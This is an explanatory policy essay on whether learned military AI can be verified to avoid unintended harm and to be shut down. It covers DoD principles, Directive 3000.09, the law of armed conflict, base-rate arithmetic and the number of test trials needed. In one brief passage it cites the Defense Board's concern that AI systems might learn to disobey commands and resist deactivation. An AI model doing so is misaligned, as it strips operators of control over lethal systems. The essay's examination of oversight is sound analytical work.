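# Verifying that military AI avoids unintended harm and can be shut down

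## What militaries require of weapons AI, and the terms needed

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in video, to steer drones and aircraft, and to help staff officers plan operations. Much of the newer software is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes largely from training on data or from trial and error, whereas older weapons software followed rules that programmers wrote. The US Defense Department has committed to building AI that can avoid unintended consequences and that it can switch off when the AI misbehaves. Whether anyone can check that a learned system meets these commitments is in dispute, and the answer depends partly on exactly what the Department promised.

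### The "governable" principle

The wording originated with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. In October 2019 the Board, then chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, proposed five ethical principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board's supporting paper, *AI Principles*, explains each one. The Department of Defense adopted all five in February 2020, though not word for word. Its text for "governable", in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, differs from the Board's in four places.

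| Clause | Board's proposal, 2019 | Department's text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment | AI systems "should be designed and engineered" | "The Department will design and engineer" |
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How the system stops | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
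| What triggers the stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Disengagement means breaking off an attack or a task while the system keeps operating. Deactivation means making a deployed system unable to act at all.

The change from "should" to "will" made the principle firmer. The effect of changing "harm" to "consequences" is harder to judge. The Board explained in a footnote that harm, under this principle, may go beyond injury to people and include damage to the Department's technical infrastructure, its communications, or its ability to conduct operations and make decisions. "Unintended consequences" is broader still because it includes harmless surprises. A tester can at least try to count harms, but needs a record of what was intended before calling a consequence unintended.

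The Board had argued over whether to require explicitly that a human be able to stop the system, and Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* describes the phrase "human or automated" as a compromise. The compromise was weak, because a system with only an automatic cut-off would have satisfied it. The adopted text doesn't specify who or what must stop the system. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and maintained that the final language kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's. According to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, he told reporters that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system.

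The Department also deleted the word "escalatory" from the Board's text. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The deletion probably matters in practice, even though the adopted text still covers unintended escalation as a kind of unintended behaviour. Escalation was the only bad behaviour the Board had named, and a contractor working from the adopted text has no particular reason to build a test for it.

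Neither version guarantees an off-switch that always works. The Board asked whether somebody should be able to completely disable every AI system, but did not call for this. It observed that the Department already uses non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department". In the same footnote, it called worries about systems that learn to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

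The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined in October 2026 how much weight the principles carry. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set out six "tenets" for carrying them out. A January 2026 strategy then directed the Department to use models whose usage policies put no limits on lawful military applications. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets that "it's not a department instruction", only a memo. Her team surveyed ten officials who were building ten AI systems. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, which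 matters because the Department can hardly shut down a misbehaving system if nobody is monitoring it. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

Weapons also fall under an older and more detailed rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Department issued the current version in January 2023. Its guidelines aim to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less damaging. An unintended engagement is the use of force against persons or objects that the operator did not mean to attack.

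The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The boundary is blurry. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, so it is also unclear whether a strike on one of them, or on some other tank nearby, would count as intended.

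In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised the directive as a set of rigorous procedures meant to ensure that weapons "function as expected and intended", operate within geographic limits and allow for termination. The summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies, lists requirements for testing and evaluation, and for humans to be able to intervene when a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways.

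The directive specifies when a system must stop an attack. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it requires systems to complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. The limits on time and place are easy enough to build in, since they require only a clock and a position fix. The other constraints are harder because the weapon has to detect when circumstances no longer match what the commander and operator intended.

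Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is less human control than officials sometimes suggest. Just Security points out that the phrase has no agreed definition and does not require an operator to control the weapon constantly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

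All of this may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no news report of a revised directive seems to have appeared by the start of December, so either the Pentagon is late or it has finished the work without announcing it. The update must follow the memorandum's policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no vendor keep the power to disable a system that troops depend on. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to the second half of the governable principle, but it makes the monitoring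 explicit.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of Congress's work on rules for military AI and autonomous weapons. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on 8 June 2026, and two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that largely follows it. The draft would require these systems to allow human supervision, to include a way to intervene or shut them down and a fail-safe for manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and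 forbid the use of AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, S. 4697, in the same weeks, one of a group of Democratic proposals with more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee's draft. In June the defence bill had yet to reach the Senate floor.

### Three kinds of learned system

The GAO counted 378 reported uses of AI across the Department as of February 2026. Three kinds of system matter most for verification.

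Target-recognition software labels the objects it finds in images or other sensor data. The Pentagon's Maven, which dates from 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and flags unusual activity for analysts. An analyst reviews its labels before any use of force. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit). Just Security, drawing on Ukrainian intelligence, reports that the V2U can use AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. If the software mislabels a truck, an analyst using Maven loses some time, but a V2U operating without human review could kill the driver.

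Learned control software steers a vehicle or an aircraft. In the best-known example, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used machine-learning software to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Such software issues a stream of steering commands. Each command changes what the software senses next, so a small error can compound, unlike a wrong label on a photograph.

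The newest systems are AI agents, which are usually built on language models and pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory. This makes them especially hard to test. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for agents that take in data and work out possible courses of action for commanders. The GAO found agentic AI among the projects it examined. NOTUS relays reports that Anthropic's language model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. A planning agent may never fire a weapon itself, and Just Security finds it unclear where such a system would fall under Directive 3000.09, which deals with weapons.

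Learning and autonomy are separate properties. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars without an operator in the early 1990s, long before modern neural networks. Such a weapon can follow a rule that a programmer wrote, for example by comparing the received signal with a stored list. An inspector can read that rule but can't read learned software in the same way.

### How a neural network learns, and why nobody can read it

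Nearly all the learned systems at issue are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a long series of layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces scores, perhaps 0.7 for "tank" and 0.2 for "truck".

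Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start out random, so the first scores are junk. Engineers then show the network examples whose right answers they know, measure how far the scores are from those answers, and have a computer shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, if $f_w(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$ with weights $w$, and $\ell$ measures the error on one example, training reduces the average error

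$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

over $n$ examples $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$, by repeating the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$. Here $\nabla L(w)$ lists how strongly the error responds to each weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. A big network goes through a very large number of such steps.

Software learning a control task usually has no correct answers to copy, so it learns by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The software acts, often in a simulator, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and the computer adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, then go through further training, some of it by reinforcement learning.

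Training reduces the error in this formula, which covers only the $n$ examples. The final weights also determine how the network responds to every other input. Those responses are usually sensible, but nothing in the program guarantees that they will be.

Reading the program does not help much either. It is a short list of instructions to multiply and add repeatedly, and the same list could run a tank detector or a cat detector. The difference is in the weights. There may be millions or billions of them, and usually no single weight represents anything like "gun barrel". People cannot tell how the system reaches a particular conclusion, which the Board called the "black box" problem. The Board considered traditional methods of checking insufficient for networks that keep learning in use. It thought that networks frozen before deployment allow some verification but still require new techniques.

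### Testing, verification, validation, assurance

Policy documents tend not to distinguish clearly between testing, verification and validation. Testing means producing data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Verification means checking that the system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that both the requirements and the system serve the real purpose.

A mistake from the Iran war shows why the last two need separate names. According to NOTUS, US forces struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Suppose that a weapon has one requirement, to hit the coordinates it receives within a few metres. A weapon that hit the school dead centre would pass verification. The failure is one of validation, since nobody wanted the school hit. (How far AI contributed to that strike is unclear.)

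An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. "This drone will not attack vehicles outside its assigned area" is a claim, and 500 flights without a violation are evidence. The argument must justify using those flights to predict the drone's behavior on the next one, over different ground and against an enemy who jams its navigation. For learned systems, the argument tends to be the hardest part of the case.

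Any such case holds only for a domain of use, meaning the stated conditions (place, time, targets, weather, opponents) for which somebody has approved the system. Under the Board's "reliable" principle, testing and assurance should cover a system's whole life within "an explicit, well-defined domain of use". In NSPM-11, the White House sets a harder standard by defining robustness as keeping up performance under a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can sample from listed conditions, but it is much less obvious how they would sample from unlisted ones.

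### The argument that verification is infeasible

An inspector might accept a learned weapon either because bad failures have proved rare enough before fielding or because someone or something will stop a failure before it does damage. The argument for infeasibility is meant to rule out both reasons. Its five premises are meant to show that nobody can verify that a learned weapon in a real war will avoid unintended harm and stop when it should. The Defense Innovation Board supplied much of the material for this argument but did not draw that conclusion. It thought that more work on assurance could "go far" towards easing the difficulties.

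1. Nobody can fully specify harm. Verification needs a written requirement, and what counts as unintended harm shifts with the target, the mission and the law. The US government took a related view of human control in 2016, when its mission to the United Nations explained, as Just Security recounts, that it had left "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague on purpose because the right level changes with the environment. The Board, for its part, listed a wrongly specified goal among the ways in which a learned system can go wrong.

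2. Neither testing nor proof can rule out rare failures. The space of possible situations is too large to cover. The Board wrote that adequate checking of several AI systems working in combination "may in fact be impossible", because nobody can test, model or simulate so many states. The premise extends that worry to single systems and adds mathematical proof to the list of methods that fall short.

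3. Evidence from before a war does not carry over to the war. The technical name for the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The Board warned that the complexity and constant change of the open world offer "many opportunities for a system to fail", and it listed deliberate attacks on the software among its particular concerns. An enemy has every reason to create situations that the testers never saw.

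4. Nobody can catch and stop the remaining failures in time. Humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time, the Board conceded, given the scale of the interactions, the time and the cost. It therefore wanted systems that detect when they have left their domain of use and then halt or call for an operator. The premise denies that such detection, or any human watching a screen, will be quick and dependable enough.

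5. Neither the system nor its monitor can recognise escalation. This goes well beyond anything the Board claimed. It warned of "escalatory dynamics" from unintended interactions with an adversary's systems, and of AI systems setting one another off in the manner of a stock-market "flash crash", and it recommended research on both escalation and deterrence. The premise rests on a further thought, that whether an act escalates a conflict depends on how the other side reads it, and no sensor on the weapon can measure that.

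## Turning "avoid unintended harm" into something a test can check

The first premise of the infeasibility argument, that nobody can fully specify harm, is true. But it is a weaker objection to testing than it seems, because testers can do a lot with a partial specification. They know the right answer to some questions about unintended harm before the trial starts. Other questions have no agreed answer, and better testing will not produce one.

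### Four kinds of unintended harm

At least four different failures go by the name.

| Kind of harm | Example | Can testers score it against a known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A drone flies on after receiving a command to turn back | Yes |
| Misidentified target | Software labels a bus as a missile launcher | Yes, if testers know what the object was |
| Correct identification, bad data | A missile hits the listed building, which stopped being a barracks years ago | Only by checking the list separately |
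| Excessive civilian harm | A commander hits a real command post, knowing that families live upstairs | No, though they can score the casualty estimate |

Malfunctions are the easiest to score. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects AI in weapons to show the same faults as self-driving cars. These include hallucinations (confident reports of things that aren't there), poor handling of uncertainty, and latent failure modes, which stay hidden until an unusual condition triggers them. A tester can score any of these against a record of what the system should have done, without a theory of harm. Latent failures are hard to observe, and the chance of seeing one depends on the number and variety of trials.

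A test for misidentified targets depends heavily on where the correct labels come from. Testers know what is on a test range because they parked the vehicles themselves, but footage from real combat has to be labelled by people, who make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Anyone labelling video of the ridge before the panicked radio call came in would probably have typed "enemy", and the mistake would have carried over into the training or grading of any network that used the label.

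Bad data is a worse version of the same problem, because the system and the answer key can share an error. If testers grade targeting software against the target database, they will count every stale entry as a success. They could instead draw a few hundred entries at random, compare each with recent pictures, and report how many are wrong. This is a good test and cheap compared with a flight trial, but it tests the database and the people who maintain it, so a contractor hired to test only the software has no particular reason to run it.

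The word "unintended" hardly fits excessive civilian harm, because the commander expects the deaths and goes ahead, though without wanting them. Directive 3000.09 addresses unintended engagements, but here the operator meant to attack the command post. The Department's governable principle covers "unintended consequences" but doesn't define whether a foreseen side effect counts as intended, so it's unclear whether these deaths fall under it.

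### What the law requires, and how much of it is measurable

An engineer who wants a written requirement might look in the law of armed conflict. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out that law's rules on attacks most fully. The United States has never ratified the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, so its appearance is almost enough to identify it as a military objective, and an engineer can write a requirement such as "in daylight, within three kilometres, flag at least 99% of tanks and at most 1% of other vehicles". A pickup truck qualifies only if fighters are using it or are about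 to.

A civilian vehicle that resembles a military one therefore poses two separate problems. Sometimes a closer look would distinguish the two, as with a crane truck and a rocket launcher, and testers can include many crane trucks in the trial and count the mistakes. But if farmers and fighters drive the same model of pickup, an image of the pickup can't show which of them is using it, so the only honest requirement may be that the weapon does not attack pickups.

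Surrender is harder to test. Nobody may attack a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Testers can stage raised hands, white cloths and dropped rifles, at dusk and in smoke, and count how often the software recognises them, but they cannot stage every possible signal. A man with one injured arm, for example, may raise the other while still holding his rifle by the barrel. Whether that is clear enough depends on what he did a moment earlier and whether the men beside him are still shooting. Testers could ask a panel of military lawyers to label such scenes and measure how often the software agrees with them, but where the lawyers disagree, there is no agreed answer to score the software against.

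Army medics may carry light weapons and remain protected from attack if they use them only to defend themselves and their patients. But a rifle is one of the best visual clues that somebody is a fighter, so a recogniser trained on ordinary examples will tend to mistake armed medics for fighters. Testers can measure how reliably it detects a red cross or red crescent armband at a given distance, and can require the weapon system to hold fire when it does. This covers only part of the rule, because protection depends on the medic's role, so medics keep it when mud hides the armband and lose it if they join an assault while wearing one.

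Ramos argues from cases like these that AI cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat. His example is a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He writes that soldiers infer which from context, whereas a computer compares pixels with learned patterns. He may be right about the streets he has in mind, but his own story shows how badly human judgement can go wrong, even with excellent support. A fairer requirement would compare the software with soldiers who see the same staged scenes. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), a paper on the ethics of developing such weapons, recommends comparing AI with the available alternatives in this way. A tester can check the requirement "no worse than trained soldiers on these scenes" without a complete definition of harm.

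The requirement still covers only these scenes. The same paper uses Roff and Danks's distinction between trust based on predictability and trust based on values. Test results support the first kind. People have the second kind in a comrade whose values they know, and they expect him to behave decently in situations nobody rehearsed. The paper considers this kind of trust much harder to develop in a machine, and testing more staged surrenders would not obviously help.

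Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate the harm from the size of the warhead, the kind of building and the hour of the day, and testers can check the estimates. If strikes with a forecast of two civilian deaths kill eleven on average, the estimator is broken. But there is no agreed unit for military advantage, and no agreed way to weigh it against lives. Outcomes don't settle whether a strike was proportionate either, because the rule concerns what the attacker expected at the time. A strike can be lawful even if it kills twenty people whom nobody had reason to think were there, and an unlawful strike may happen to kill no one. An armed force can still write a testable rule, for example that every strike above a certain number of expected deaths goes to a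 senior commander. Testers can verify that these strikes reach the commander, who then has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

Precaution is easier to test than the other two rules because much of it is procedure. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An auditor can check whether anyone compared the target with imagery less than a month old and looked for civilians nearby. "Feasible" is still a judgement, though, and checks that are feasible for one strike a day may not be for a thousand. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon strategy launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack, and that the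 Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. That is an informed guess that can't be tested, but ending the programme also removed steps that an auditor could have checked.

The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Suppose a drafter sets one by requiring that at least 95% of the vehicles a system flags as hostile really be hostile. Whether the system passes then depends as much on where it is used as on its software.

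### How a 99% recogniser can be wrong half the time

A recogniser that flags 99% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of all others can still be wrong about half of the vehicles it flags. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, 10,000 vehicles would include 100 hostile ones, of which it would flag 99. It would also flag 99 of the other 9,900.

In general, if $p$ is the share of vehicles that are hostile, $s$ the share of hostile vehicles that the software flags, and $f$ the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

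$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

If the domain of use is narrowed to a place where 1 vehicle in 2 is hostile, perhaps a stretch of front that most civilians have left, the recogniser correctly flags 4,950 out of 10,000 vehicles and wrongly flags 50. That makes 99% of its flags right. The software is the same in every row of the table below.

| Share of vehicles that are hostile | Hostile vehicles flagged, per 10,000 | Other vehicles flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
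|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

To get from 50% to 99% on the original road by improving the software, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to about 0.01%. Testers would then need a great many trials to show that the rate was that low. Moving the weapon somewhere else would take much less work.

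The example also shows why "99% accurate" is a bad requirement. On the road where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, this recogniser labels 99% of vehicles correctly, but so would a broken one that never flagged anything. A usable requirement must state both error rates and the share of vehicles expected to be hostile where the weapon is approved for use.

The arithmetic assumes that the two error rates stay the same from place to place, and they probably won't. Near a front, the vehicles that aren't hostile will often be ambulances or the army's own trucks, which look more like enemy trucks than family cars do. If half the vehicles there are hostile and the software wrongly flags 10% of the others, the share of flags that are correct falls from 99% to 91%, below the drafter's 95% requirement.

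Checking each flagged vehicle a second time would help a lot if the second check's errors were independent of the first's. On the original road, with an independent check that had the same error rates, 99% of the vehicles flagged twice would be hostile. But the same software checking the same truck a second later will tend to repeat its mistake. Different sensors do better, though Ramos had three sources that must have seemed separate, and all three were wrong at once.

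### Limits in place of a definition of harm

Narrowing the domain may offer a way around the first premise. Instead of defining harm, an armed force can limit a weapon's target types, area, time and number of engagements so that it can do little harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended limits like these since 2021, and Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area. If a munition may attack only once, only against transmitting naval radars, and only within one ten-kilometre square of open sea during a thirty-minute period, its testers hardly need to define surrender. Even Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude.

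Limits also cap the damage. If a drone can make at most $N$ attacks, and a share $q$ of the vehicles it flags are hostile, the expected number of wrong attacks is at most $N(1-q)$. For a drone with two shots, that is at most one per mission on the road where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile ($q = 0.5$), and at most 0.02 where 1 in 2 is ($q = 0.99$). Testers can check the limits on area, time and number without defining harm.

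So the first premise doesn't by itself make verification infeasible, because a requirement can be checkable and useful without mentioning harm. Its usefulness depends on how closely the limits it sets correspond to the harm, and in several places they correspond poorly.

The limit on target type, such as "tanks only", is the weakest because the weapon applies it with the same learned recogniser whose errors prompted the limit. Limits of any kind also fail to safeguard protected people who fall within them, such as a crew surrendering beside their tank or the people in an ambulance crossing the approved area. A weapon aimed only at objects can still kill people. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) gives the example of debris from a target falling on an inhabited area.

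Lundgren and Wood point out that some landmines count as autonomous weapons under the most widely accepted definition. A mine covers a tiny area and attacks only once, so it meets two of the limits about as strictly as any weapon could. But mines go on killing civilians for decades because nothing limits how long they stay active or who walks there.

A ceiling for each weapon also doesn't cap the total harm in a campaign. A thousand two-shot drones, each with an expected 0.02 wrong attacks, would make about twenty wrong attacks in total. The limits are also hard to choose. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that the settings to which a weapon should be confined are harder to identify for AI-enabled weapons than for conventional ones, because their failures are harder to predict. Choosing the limits therefore requires some of the evidence that they were meant to make unnecessary.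 It also requires software that stays the same after approval. Lundgren and Wood think that weapons that keep learning in use almost certainly cannot go through the testing that permissible fielding requires.

None of these limits would catch a wrong entry on a target list.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the toll at no fewer than 168 dead (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Later counts came to 156, including 120 schoolchildren. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show the building inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By August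 2017, such images would also have shown a football pitch.

Those dates fit the reports that US records still listed the school as a military facility. An entry from 2012 could have been correct at the time but wrong for about a decade by the time of the strike. A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission found the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that it was hit accidentally during an attack on the base next door. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its finding and the reports of outdated records can both be true, because a crew can deliberately target a building that its records misidentify.

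AI's part is much less clear. The US military has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data during the campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. If those figures are right, Maven probably handled this target at some stage. They don't show whether software proposed the school, passed along an entry that people had made years before, or made no difference. The Pentagon's investigation might answer this, but four months after the strike the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor formally released any findings (Associated Press, in 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). Members of Congress were still demanding the findings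 on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

Whatever AI contributed, limits on area, time and number would not have saved the school. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates already meets the strictest version of each limit. Comparing every entry on the target list with recent images, and holding back any building with signs of civilian use, such as a new football pitch, might have worked. Software could do much of this. Ramos thinks the outcome in 2009 might have been different if AI had flagged contradictions between his sources. Requiring a person to approve each strike is a weaker remedy. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled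 decisions. An officer working only from the file on Minab would have read the same wrong entry.

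## How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

Even when testers can score a requirement, such as "does not fire on ambulances", they still have to show that violations are rare. The second premise of the infeasibility argument is that neither testing nor proof can show this. Whether testing can show it depends largely on how rare the violations have to be.

### Three thousand clean trials

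Say that a system fails in a share $p$ of trials, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. Testers who have seen $n$ clean trials can ask how bad the system could be and still have had a 5% chance of such a run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

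$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The drone in the earlier assurance case example made 500 flights without a violation. At 95% confidence, those flights rule out only violation rates above about 1 in 170. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a violation.

If testers are willing to accept one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05,$$

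which gives $p \approx 4.74/n$. The 3,000 trials become about 4,740.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean run at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.74 million | 820 years |

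"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate at or above the stated one would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system is good enough. A system can also fail the test despite being much better than required. If it fails once in 10,000 trials on average, a tenth of the allowed rate, it will still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

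Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will accept. Suppose they plan for 3,000 clean trials but extend the run to 4,740 after a single failure. This raises the probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6% for a system that fails once in 1,000 trials. Fixing the fault and keeping the old count is worse, because the earlier trials tested different software.

The formula does not include the number of possible situations, so a random sample of 3,000 supports the same bound whether it comes from a million situations or a trillion, just as a pollster needs no larger a sample for India than for Belgium. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, friendly forces and enemy actions that a system may meet could easily run to billions or trillions. Very low target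 rates and the difficulty of sampling a war at random can prevent testing from showing that a failure is rare, but the number of situations, which the second premise gives as its reason, does not do so by itself.

### Driverless cars and flight computers

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), made the classic case for pessimism in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software such as flight controls, for which a typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

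Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the decline in the failure rate. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

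The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can confirm that independence by experiment. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce a joint failure, even though joint failures would be hundreds of times more frequent than independence predicts. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have.

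*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, for cars about as safe as human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

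Butler and Finelli saw two options when a reliability requirement is too strict to verify by testing. One is to accept a requirement that tests can verify, and the other is to give up on measuring reliability by experiment. They considered neither very appealing for aircraft, but many useful requirements for weapons are testable. For example, testers can check that a weapon fires at the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements if they can stage 3,000 realistic engagements.

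Testing also takes less time if the system makes few decisions and testers can run each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion would take over a million years for a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day, if each takes a tenth of a second to test. They doubted that many real systems would be so easy to test, partly because somebody has to check every answer. Target-recognition software comes closer than flight controls do because it can process stored images all night, although people have to establish what each image shows.

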